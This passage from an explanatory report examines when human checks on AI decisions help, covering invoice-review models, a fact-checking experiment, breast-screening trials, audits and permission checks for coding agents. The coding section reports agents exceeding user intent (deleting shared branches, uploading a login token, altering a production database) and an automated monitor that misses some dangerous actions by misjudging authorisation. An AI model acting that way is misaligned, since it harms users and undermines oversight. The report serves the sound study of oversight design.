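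Conversation looks more promising, but discussing every invoice would raise *k*, and it isn't clear that an office would have the time. The participants were also solving problems they knew were difficult, rather than looking for a rare fault among hundreds of routine cases. The models are old by now, and a person may have less to add to a current one.

### When advice helps, harms or should give way to automation

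Amin and colleagues propose a model of why the same advice can help one person and harm another. In it, the gain from AI advice equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. Someone who used the advice perfectly could never do worse with it than without it, since they could always ignore it.

The model focuses on one misuse of advice, correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's advice as independent evidence when it partly repeats what they already know. For example, a clerk may think an invoice looks genuine because it quotes a real order number. The AI then approves it for the same reason, and the clerk counts the order number twice.

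The result depends on how informative the AI is compared with the person, and on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. An AI rated 1 is as informative as the person. The thresholds below come from the model's formulas and assume that the person's evidence is exactly as informative as what was known beforehand.

| Overlap | Person alone does best | Person with AI does best | AI alone does best |
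|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | AI rated below 1.55 | AI rated above 1.55 |
| 67% | AI rated below 0.68 | AI rated 0.68 to 1.10 | AI rated above 1.10 |
| 85% | AI rated below 1 | Never | AI rated above 1 |

When overlap is low, even a weak AI helps. At 67% overlap, the harm from double counting outweighs the benefit of the new information a weak AI adds, so the AI has to improve before it is worth consulting. At 85%, the office should always use either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

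In every row, a good enough AI does better without the person. This fits the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was stronger, but the result depends on people continuing to double count. Amin and colleagues suggest that training or better displays could keep the combination ahead for longer. The model also leaves out labour costs, which would make unchecked AI the better choice sooner, and assumes that people take in all the evidence in front of them. Limited attention is mentioned only as another possible source of error.

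To avoid overlap with the AI, a checker in the payment office should probably spend time gathering evidence the AI lacks. Phoning the supplier about a changed bank account provides such evidence, so that check could remain worthwhile long after the AI gets better at reading documents. Rereading the invoice and order that the AI has already compared adds little, however carefully the clerk does it.

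## Dividing a task so that AI decides some cases and people the rest

The cost formulas treat all invoices of a given type alike, but an AI's confidence usually varies widely among them. Under selective automation, a clerk gets only the doubtful invoices and can spend several minutes on each, instead of a few seconds on every invoice.

### Two thresholds and a limited number of hours

The AI first scores each invoice, in this example with its estimated probability that the office should pay it. The office sets two thresholds. The AI pays invoices that score above the upper one and refuses those below the lower one, and a clerk decides those in between. The office must also decide whether the clerk sees the score.

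The scores need to be calibrated, which means that about 90% of the invoices scored 90% should turn out to be payable. If the raw scores are off, the office can group past invoices by raw score and replace each score with the share of its group that was payable.

As an invented example, suppose the office has 1,000 invoices and a clerk who spends six minutes on each and decides 95% of them correctly. For simplicity, suppose also that paying a bad invoice does as much harm as refusing a good one.

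| AI's probability that the office should pay | Invoices | Mistakes if the AI decides | Mistakes if the clerk decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 600 | 0.6 | 30 |
| 99% | 200 | 2 | 10 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 60% | 60 | 24 | 3 |
| 2% | 40 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 37.4 | 50 |

The clerk makes more mistakes than the AI overall, but fewer on the 160 invoices scored 60% or 90%. Thresholds of 10% and 95% would send the clerk exactly those invoices, which would take 16 hours to process. If the clerk has less time, the office should lower the upper threshold so that the clerk gets only the most doubtful invoices.

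| Clerk's hours | Invoices the clerk decides | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37.4 |
| 6 | 60 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 14.4 |
| 16 | 160 | 11.4 |
| 36 | 360 | 19.4 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50 |

The clerk's first six hours prevent 21 mistakes, and the next ten prevent five. Beyond that, extra hours add mistakes, because the clerk takes over invoices that the AI gets right more often than the clerk does. If paying a bad invoice did more harm than refusing a good one, the office should raise both thresholds, so that the AI pays fewer invoices alone and refuses more.

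An office can also set a threshold by workload alone. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, lists a simulation whose threshold was meant to let AI clear about half of all scans without a human reading them. Choosing a threshold this way keeps the work within the available hours but does not limit mistakes.

The weakest assumption in the example is that the clerk is right 95% of the time at every score. Invoices that confuse the AI may confuse the clerk too. If the clerk gets only 75% of the 60-point group right, total mistakes with 16 hours of work rise from 11.4 to 23.4. The office needs to know how accurate people are at each score to set the thresholds well.

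### Measuring people's accuracy at each score

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) builds a method on that one measurement. For a yes-or-no question, let *x* be the AI's calibrated probability that the answer is yes, and let *V*(*x*) be the share of cases that people get right after seeing *x*. The AI alone would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. To get the most right answers, an organisation should automate the cases where the AI's probability of being right is higher than *V*(*x*) and leave the rest to people.

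The method does not require a theory of how people think. A person may distrust the AI, trust their own hunches too much or stop trying when the AI sounds sure, but *V*(*x*) includes these effects because it measures how often the person is right. An organisation can estimate *V*(*x*) from past decisions if the people making them saw the AI's probability and someone later established the right answers.

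We can predict how accurate people would be under an untested arrangement if we assume that their accuracy depends only on the probability they are given. Someone told "70%" should then be equally accurate whether the AI scored every case at 70% or half at 50% and half at 90%. If people can't see the AI's scores, they know only the average for the cases they receive, so *V* at that average predicts their accuracy.

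The shape of *V* then determines how much the AI should reveal. In the experiment below, the estimated curve puts people's accuracy at 73% when *x* is 0.24, 64% at 0.57 and 79% at 0.81. If 42% of the cases in a batch score 0.24 and the rest score 0.81, the average is 0.57. People should get about 76% of these cases right if they see each score, but 64% if they know only the average. When the curve bends upwards like this (is convex), showing the exact score is at least as good as giving a less precise one. If confident predictions made people much lazier, the curve could bend the other way, and hiding some scores would then help.

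### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on people recruited online in the United States, who judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and each correct answer earned them 35 cents and a better chance of winning $20. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, was right on 73.3% of statements on its own.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI, but on different statements. People did better than the AI when it gave a probability between 33% and 69%, but outside that range they did worse than if they had followed it. At 50%, where the AI could only guess, they were right 62% of the time.

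People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided, an example of effort crowd-out. Yet they overruled confident predictions too often, mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found out themselves. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to give the AI's information its proper weight would add 0.1 points. Earlier work found that professional radiologists judged their own information fairly well but distrusted the AI. An office would therefore need to find out which problem its own clerks have.

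In the second stage, 2,000 other people judged eight statements under each of five arrangements, in random order. The times below are averages over all statements, including those nobody read.

| Arrangement | Correct | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad levels | 72.5% | 45 |
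| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% | 16 |
| AI decides the confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 |

Selective automation did better than every arrangement in which people decided everything, and took less than half the time. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining statements added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. It helped so little because *V* is nearly flat in the middle of the probability range, so a person gains little from learning that the AI puts a statement at 45% rather than 55%.

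The first-stage curve predicted all five results to within 1.6 percentage points. The largest error was for people working without AI. They did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easy for them.

The best arrangement was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, but it took 20 seconds of human time per statement, or about 21 minutes for each additional right answer. As applied here, the method measures only accuracy. A payment office that also considered wages would automate a wider range of cases, unless its mistakes were much more serious than a wrong answer in a quiz.

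Agarwal and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o's scores with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and kept the human curve as measured.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best selective automation | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

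With the newer model, having people decide everything would lower accuracy by more than three points. The best arrangement would still give people about 139 of every 1,000 statements to decide, but this would add only three or four right answers. These figures are predictions, since nobody reran the experiment. Even the small gain is uncertain, because 12 of the 20 supposed model errors that the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

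### What people do when the AI withholds its view

In that experiment, people who got no prediction were told how likely a statement was to be true on average. Real systems may show nothing instead, and people may infer something from the missing prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Under selective prediction, the AI shows the predictions that are likely to help and withholds those likely to mislead. The clinicians still made every decision themselves.

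The clinicians read descriptions of real hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition has its own treatment. Every clinician assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all of the AI's predictions. The other group saw only some of them, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. Clinicians in this group had to confirm beforehand that they understood the message expressed no opinion about the patient.

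The results below cover only the conditions for which the system identified a prediction as potentially harmful.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about their original level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the misleading advice. When they saw a warning about pneumonia but none about heart failure, they may have assumed the heart was fine. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating these patients may be more dangerous than overtreating them.

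Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work and by two points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more physicians. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue might explain a little of the difference. However, the test favored selective prediction because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the system hid every wrong prediction. A working system would have to rely on its own confidence and would show some wrong predictions.

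The payment office could have the same problem if its AI marked the amount and the order as correct but left the bank account blank. A clerk might well take the blank to mean the account was fine.

### Breast screening

MASAI, a large randomised trial in Sweden, tested a cautious form of selective automation in breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although nearly all show no cancer. For one group of women in the trial, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, with the AI marking suspicious areas. The comparison group had the usual two readings without AI.

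*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reports the figures on detection, recalls and workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results, on cancers that appeared after a clear screening, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. About 106,000 women took part.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
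| Women recalled for more tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 44% fewer | |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that is diagnosed between two screenings, or within two years of the last one. Counting these cancers is the best available measure of how many a programme missed. The trial shows that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but the difference of 0.2 per 1,000 could be chance. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, a much larger difference, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some of the women with these cancers will have benefited from earlier treatment, but others may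 have had a cancer that would never have harmed them.

Jessie Gommers, the trial's lead author, has stressed that at least one radiologist still reads each scan, AJMC reports. The AI decided only which scans needed a second reader, so the trial did not test unchecked AI. Because the AI also marked suspicious areas, the trial can't separate the benefit of better sorting from the benefit of the marks.

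Results elsewhere are similar, but the evidence is weaker. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. The radiologists chose whether to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In Britain, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated replacing the second reader with Google's AI on past scans. Reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. A simulation can't show how radiologists would behave if they knew that the only other reader was an AI.

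Another British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, added AI without removing any human readers. Two people read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against a recall but the AI flagged the scan, two or three senior readers looked at it again. This takes extra human time, but that time goes to the scans where people are most likely to have missed something.

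England launched a trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening in November 2026 that is to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). A second large trial is badly needed, because the only randomised evidence that AI increases detection comes from one country and one AI system, as *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, notes. The review also pooled studies of AI reading scans alone. On average, the AI gave a scan with cancer a higher score than one without in about 89% of pairs, but the plausible range for a new programme was 73% to 96%.

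### Confident mistakes, drift and a queue of hard cases

The most serious weakness of selective automation is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. In the worked example, the AI pays 800 invoices without review and should get about 2.6 of them wrong. If it is overconfident and actually gets 2% wrong, it makes 16 bad payments, and total mistakes rise from 11.4 to about 25. The clerk's queue looks the same as before, so the clerk has no sign that anything is wrong. Complaints from suppliers will reveal invoices that were wrongly refused, but not fraudulent ones that were paid.

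Such blind spots can be common in breast screening. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 46 interval cancers and found that the AI had correctly identified 35% of them. The sample is small, and some of the cancers may have been invisible at screening. Still, if an AI rates a scan as normal, the scan won't be sent for extra reading, whatever the threshold.

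Thresholds also go out of date. When hospitals ran Google's AI on live scans, the scores were distributed differently from those on the past scans, so the threshold needed resetting. A software update can also change the scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%, while both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. This change was an improvement, but a programme that kept its old threshold after an update would still be running an arrangement it had not tested.

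Sorting also changes the mix of cases people see. In the worked example, about 8% of all invoices are bad, but 21% of those in the clerk's queue are. This should help, because people miss a smaller share of faults when faults are common. People may also adjust when they know that only doubtful cases reach them. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that if AI decided the statements it rated above 58% likely to be true, people would get 65.3% of the rest right. An estimate that left out this adjustment was 61.2%.

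The reverse applies to scans with low scores that one radiologist still reads. Suppose screening would find six cancers among 1,000 scans, and the tenth of scans with the top score include 87% of the cancers. Among the other 900 scans, the rate is then about one cancer in 1,200. A radiologist who knows this has good reason to hurry, and the prevalence effect would make those few cancers easier to miss. The MASAI results suggest that any extra missed cancers did not outweigh the benefits of sorting, at least in that trial.

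Hard cases also take longer than easy ones, so automating the easy ones saves a smaller share of time than of cases. If invoices take six minutes on average but the 160 doubtful ones take 12, automating the other 840 saves 68% of the clerk's hours, not 84%. The remaining work has no easy stretches, and clerks who never handle ordinary invoices may lose the skill to do so when the AI fails. They may also forget what a normal invoice looks like, which they need to know to recognise an odd one.

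### Random audits

The office can estimate how many mistakes the AI makes when it decides alone by picking some of those decisions at random and having a clerk decide the same invoices without seeing what the AI decided. The sample has to be random because payments that somebody complained about, or that are in the clerk's queue, are not typical.

To estimate a fault rate *p* to within a margin *w*, at the usual 95% confidence level, the office needs roughly

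*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *w*²

audits. For a rate of about 0.3% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, that is about 2,900. Often the office only needs to know that the rate is below some limit, which takes fewer. The table gives the number of audits needed to conclude that the rate is below 1%.

| Faults found | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The smallest audit takes little work, but a good system will often fail it. If the true rate is 0.325%, as in the worked example, an audit of 299 payments has only a 38% chance of finding no faults. The same system has about a 76% chance of passing an audit of 773 payments that allows up to three faults. The office should pick a row in advance, because extending the audit each time a system fails makes a bad system more likely to pass eventually.

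If the office handles 1,000 invoices a week, a clerk could audit 20 of the automatic payments each week in two hours. If the fault rate jumped to 5%, the clerk would have a 64% chance of finding at least one faulty payment in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks. If it rose to only 1%, reaching a 95% chance would take about 15 weeks. Even at the normal rate, the clerk would find a fault in about one week in 17, so a single fault is a reason to audit more payments rather than to switch the AI off.

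Auditors make mistakes too. If they catch 80% of faults and report a rate of 0.4%, the true rate is about 0.5%. False alarms distort the estimate more. If the true rate is 0.3% and an auditor wrongly rejects 1% of good payments, there will be about three false alarms for every faulty payment in the sample. A second person should therefore examine every payment an auditor rejects.

The office can audit large payments more often than small ones, provided it corrects for the difference when it adds up the results. If it audits one large payment in ten and one small payment in 100, each fault it finds in a large payment represents about ten faults, and each one it finds in a small payment represents about 100.

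Audits also give clerks some practice on routine invoices and a regular reminder of what a normal one looks like. If 20 unmarked audit invoices are added to a weekly queue of 160, about one invoice in nine will be a case that was easy for the AI.

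## When an automated check replaces a human one: permission prompts in coding

Selective automation leaves the doubtful cases to a person. Many programmers who use coding agents now go further and let a second AI do most of the checking. They see only some of the actions it rejects.

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, often with the programmer's own access rights, so one bad command can delete work or disrupt a live service. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, lists mistakes that agents made inside the company. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. In a third, an agent tried to restructure a production database (one that a live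 service depends on). Each time, the agent was trying to help but did more than the user wanted.

A permission prompt gives a person the chance to stop such a command. By default, Claude Code used to wait for the user's approval before most actions that changed files, ran commands or used the network. This is checked AI, with the person checking single actions instead of finished work. Users who tired of the prompts could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes effort to maintain, or turn the prompts off and have no protection.

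In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. Anthropic explained the change a week earlier in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Later versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, according to *Permission modes* in Anthropic's product documentation. Users can still switch back to approving actions themselves.

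### What the check blocks and when a person decides

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit most files in its project folder without a check, since the user can review the edits later. Most other actions, mainly commands and network requests, go to the second model unless the user has already set a rule for them. That model judges whether each action is dangerous and whether the user asked for it.

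| Blocked by default | Allowed by default |
|---|---|
| Mass deletion in cloud storage | Deleting jobs the agent itself started in the session |
| Permanently destroying files that existed before the session | Editing files in the project folder |
| Sending sensitive data to outside systems | Read-only web requests |
| Releasing code to a live service | Sending code to the project's own repository |
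| Granting new access rights | Installing software the project already lists |

The user can lift many of these blocks by asking for the exact action, but a general request to tidy up isn't enough. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission. Users can also keep particular decisions for themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, describes a manager who stopped auto mode from approving emails and chat messages to other people.

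The check works in two stages to limit false alarms. The first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and errs towards blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first has flagged. In the tests Anthropic published in March, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%, but increased the share of missed dangerous actions, taken from real agent sessions, from 6.6% to 17%.

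The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true share could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. No person sees the missed actions before they take effect, just as no clerk sees the invoices that an AI gets wrong with high confidence.

At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions, on average, before the check had blocked 20 of them. But false alarms cluster when the check doesn't know that a company's own server is safe to use, and according to Anthropic's documentation, missing information of this kind is the usual cause of repeated blocks. A user who gets the decision back may therefore expect another false alarm and approve the action by habit too.

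### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to use the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving the dangerous command did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The automated check judged the same commands.

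| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped 13.6% of the commands and the automated check stopped 89.0%. Requiring approval from both would have raised detection only to 89.6%, and people would have had to answer every prompt again. People and the check tended to miss the same commands. People stopped 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only six, or about 5%, of the 116 it allowed. They would have stopped about 16 of those 116 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's.

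Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's detection rate did not change. The testers' decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but some of it could reflect which testers had seen that many prompts, since someone who approves everything immediately will reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who reads each one.

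People can catch a much larger share of bad requests when those requests are common and the prompts are easy to understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages, and the prompts described each action in plain language. People who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of those seven. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap only to how common bad requests were, but people can clearly catch more than 13.6% under some conditions.

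Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision. If a programmer took as long on each prompt, one command in 1,000 was dangerous, and the programmer caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, they would spend about 16 hours on prompts for each dangerous command they stopped. By the break-even condition, the prompts are worth answering only if stopping that command saves more than 16 hours of work. Preventing the loss of a production database might save that much, unlike preventing the loss of a folder of test files.

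### Whether programmers would do better on their own projects

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in a result that favoured fewer interruptions. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. People protecting their own work may well read the prompts more carefully.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. About 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, but only 48% said they read requests carefully, while 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people who have stopped noticing what they approve may not report it. To match the automated check, programmers would have to stop more than six times as many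 dangerous commands as the testers did, and higher stakes alone seem unlikely to make that much difference.

The testers may also have had too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes the usual prompt as a raw command on a single line, which gives a person less information than a plan or a list of changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) adds that prompts show commands rather than their effects on the user's files. For example, a user can't tell what a script will do by reading the command that runs it. Poor information can't easily explain why testers did worse later in a session, though, because nothing suggests that the later prompts were less informative.

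Every planted command in the test was clearly dangerous, which probably also favoured the check. The danger of a real command often depends on what the user meant. If a programmer asks an agent to delete old branches, only the programmer knows whether that includes the copies colleagues use. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently tested the automated checks in three coding agents and found weaknesses on ambiguous actions.

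### What the usage data can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

The approval rate would be just as high if most requests were safe. Suppose that one request in 100 is dangerous. A user who stops 70% of the dangerous requests and rejects 2.3% of the safe ones approves 97% overall, the same share as a user who reads nothing and rejects 3% at random.

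The rejected plans are ambiguous too. A programmer may reject a plan because it takes the wrong approach or is missing a step, without seeing any danger in it. The 39% shows that people engage with some requests for approval, but not that they would spot a harmful command in a plan.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts had become a burden. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance. So for many actions, auto mode added a check where there had been none, and even a check that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a large improvement over no check.

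Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

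These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. The same percentages could arise even if auto mode prevented no harm, as in the invented figures below.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unintended harm | 63 | 63 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

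Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck describes an engineer who leaves auto mode when a session involves production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because they offer more opportunities for it. Some of the harmful actions may also have run under a user's standing rules, without any prompt. On the other hand, an agent may get more done in an auto mode session, in which case comparing whole sessions would understate the benefit of the automated check.

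The harm figures are therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment. They are consistent with auto mode being safer, but they can't show how much harm it prevented.

### Why replacement was reasonable here

The evidence supports replacing habitual approval with an automated check, but not replacing careful review. Anthropic similarly still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and it concedes in its March article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully. This advice assumes that people will read those few requests better than the testers read theirs. The experiment did not examine whether they would.

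Permission prompts were a good candidate for automation partly because they are so frequent. Anthropic estimates that developers make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Most are alike, so people easily start answering out of habit, whereas the automated check's detection rate held steady in the experiment however long the session lasted. The decisions are also urgent because the agent has to wait for an answer. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, which lets one person run more agents at once.

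Researchers can also choose clearly dangerous commands in advance, plant them among ordinary ones, and measure how many a person and a model each stop. A false alarm usually does little harm because the agent can try another way, and the user can take over if the blocks continue.

Referring actions to a person helps only if that person pays attention. In another group in Yan's study, a model approved eight harmless actions and left people to decide the other ten, including all seven that went too far. They stopped 54% of those seven, no better than people who saw all 18 prompts. Fewer prompts may still help in a long session, since 18 are probably too few to tire anyone. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that sending the reviewer more actions can make the outcome less safe, though it did not test this on people.

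In the payment office, comparing an account number with the supplier's file is a similar decision. It comes up all day, the office can plant wrong numbers to test the check, and a clerk can look into any mismatch before the money goes out. The office has to decide less often whether a new supplier is genuine, and it has days to do so, but it may not learn for months that it was wrong. It would therefore struggle to show that an automated check made this decision better than a clerk.

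## How to design human checks that stay effective

An office may have to keep a person on a check even when software could do it faster. If a mistake would be expensive enough, a second safeguard can be worth having even if it rarely works. Customers or courts may want someone who can explain a decision and answer for it. Some mistakes can be noticed only by someone who knows facts that aren't in any system, such as a discount a manager agreed to over the phone. In some fields, the law requires human oversight.

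### The duty of oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The AI in the recruiter experiment would probably count as high-risk, but one that matches invoices to orders probably would not.

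The European Commission's *Article 14* (text as of July 27, 2026) requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

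A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for systems under Annex III and from August 2, 2028 for those under Annex I. If a model of a system is already on the market by then, its provider can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly.

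Instructions alone do not prevent automation bias, so reviewers who know about it can still be unable to resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn reviewers about over-reliance, but the reviewers' employer decides how many cases they must review per hour.

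### Whether a duty of oversight can do harm

Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

In the cost comparison, using a poor AI checked by a clerk who missed nearly all its errors cost more than twice as much as manual work. An office might still buy such a system because a clerk signs off every payment, even if it would never run the system unchecked.

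Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this case before the agency could use the algorithm. Policy in the United States seems to be moving in the opposite direction. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that a human reviewer is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government.

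In reply to such criticism, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept that the evidence is mixed but point to cases in which operators did find a machine's errors. They argue that oversight works when the overseer meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
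- **Self-control:** the person can choose an action and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

In their view, the first three conditions are also enough to make someone morally responsible. It would therefore be unfair to blame a clerk for missing a fraud if the clerk cannot see the supplier's file or has to approve 400 payments an hour.

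The four conditions help explain why a check fails, but a check can appear to meet all of them and still catch very few errors. Green is right to ask for evidence first, at least where a test is easy to run. Public approval makes more sense for a government agency than for a payment office. No trial is large enough to show that people would catch a disaster that happens once in ten years.

### Planted test items

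Airports continuously test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, software that adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the software added it. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get hardly any feedback, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out.

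*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the planted images, so scores on planted images overstate how well people detect real threats. But screeners with higher scores also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher corresponded to about an 85% chance of passing a covert test, rather than 79%.

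Planting targets may also make people better at finding real ones. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Adding planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. In another experiment, 67 of the participants saw planted targets of only one kind, and they got no better at finding the other kind. So an office that plants only duplicate invoices should not expect its clerks to notice more changed bank accounts.

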